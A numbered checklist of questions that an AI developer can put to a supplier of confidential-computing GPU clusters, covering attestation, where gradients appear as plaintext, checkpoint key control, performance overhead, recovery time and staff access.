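1. **What is the largest training job you have run with confidential mode on every GPU?** Ask for a report that gives the number of GPUs, the model, the length of the run and the number of interruptions, and speak to the customer if there was one. An ordinary benchmark on 8,192 GPUs does not count.

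2. **Can I rent this exact configuration today?** The supplier should name the server, CPU, GPU mode, driver and firmware, and commit to a delivery date. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims support across Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin but refers readers to a separate list for the supported configurations, so the supplier should find its own there.

3. **Where do gradients exist as plaintext between a GPU in one rack and a GPU in another?** A good answer is a diagram that shows who holds the key at each point, including inside the switches and network cards. The developer can check it by sending a known pattern and searching shared memory and network captures for it.

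4. **How fast is an all-reduce between racks in confidential mode?** The supplier should show results at several message sizes, with the mode on and off. If GPUDirect RDMA does not work, it should also show how many CPU cores the transfer uses.

5. **How much longer will my training step take?** Time the same code on the same machines in both modes, using a model of the same shape with random weights. Asad and Grunseid saw single runs vary by about two percentage points, so a claimed loss of 1% needs repeated runs behind it.

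6. **How do I know that the attested devices are the ones running my job?** Ask for a sample of the signed evidence for a whole rack and check it with a verifier that the supplier does not control. Then have the supplier include a report from a GPU in another rack, which the verifier should reject.

7. **Can anyone but me decrypt a checkpoint?** Withdraw the key and try to restore the checkpoint, which should fail. Then restore the key, offer the job an older checkpoint and confirm that it refuses that too.

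8. **How long does recovery take?** Switch off a tray without warning and time the interval until training resumes, including attestation, key release and loading. Repeat the test while the attestation service is offline.

9. **What can your staff see and change during the run?** The supplier should provide a list of telemetry fields and of everyone who can reach the management controllers and DPUs. Ask it to switch a spare GPU to developer-tools mode, and confirm that the key service then refuses to release keys to that tray.

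10. **Which attacks does your claim exclude?** Ask for a written threat model that covers probes on the memory bus, compromised firmware and a stolen signing key. It should state how quickly the supplier will tell customers about a new attack and who pays for the interrupted run.
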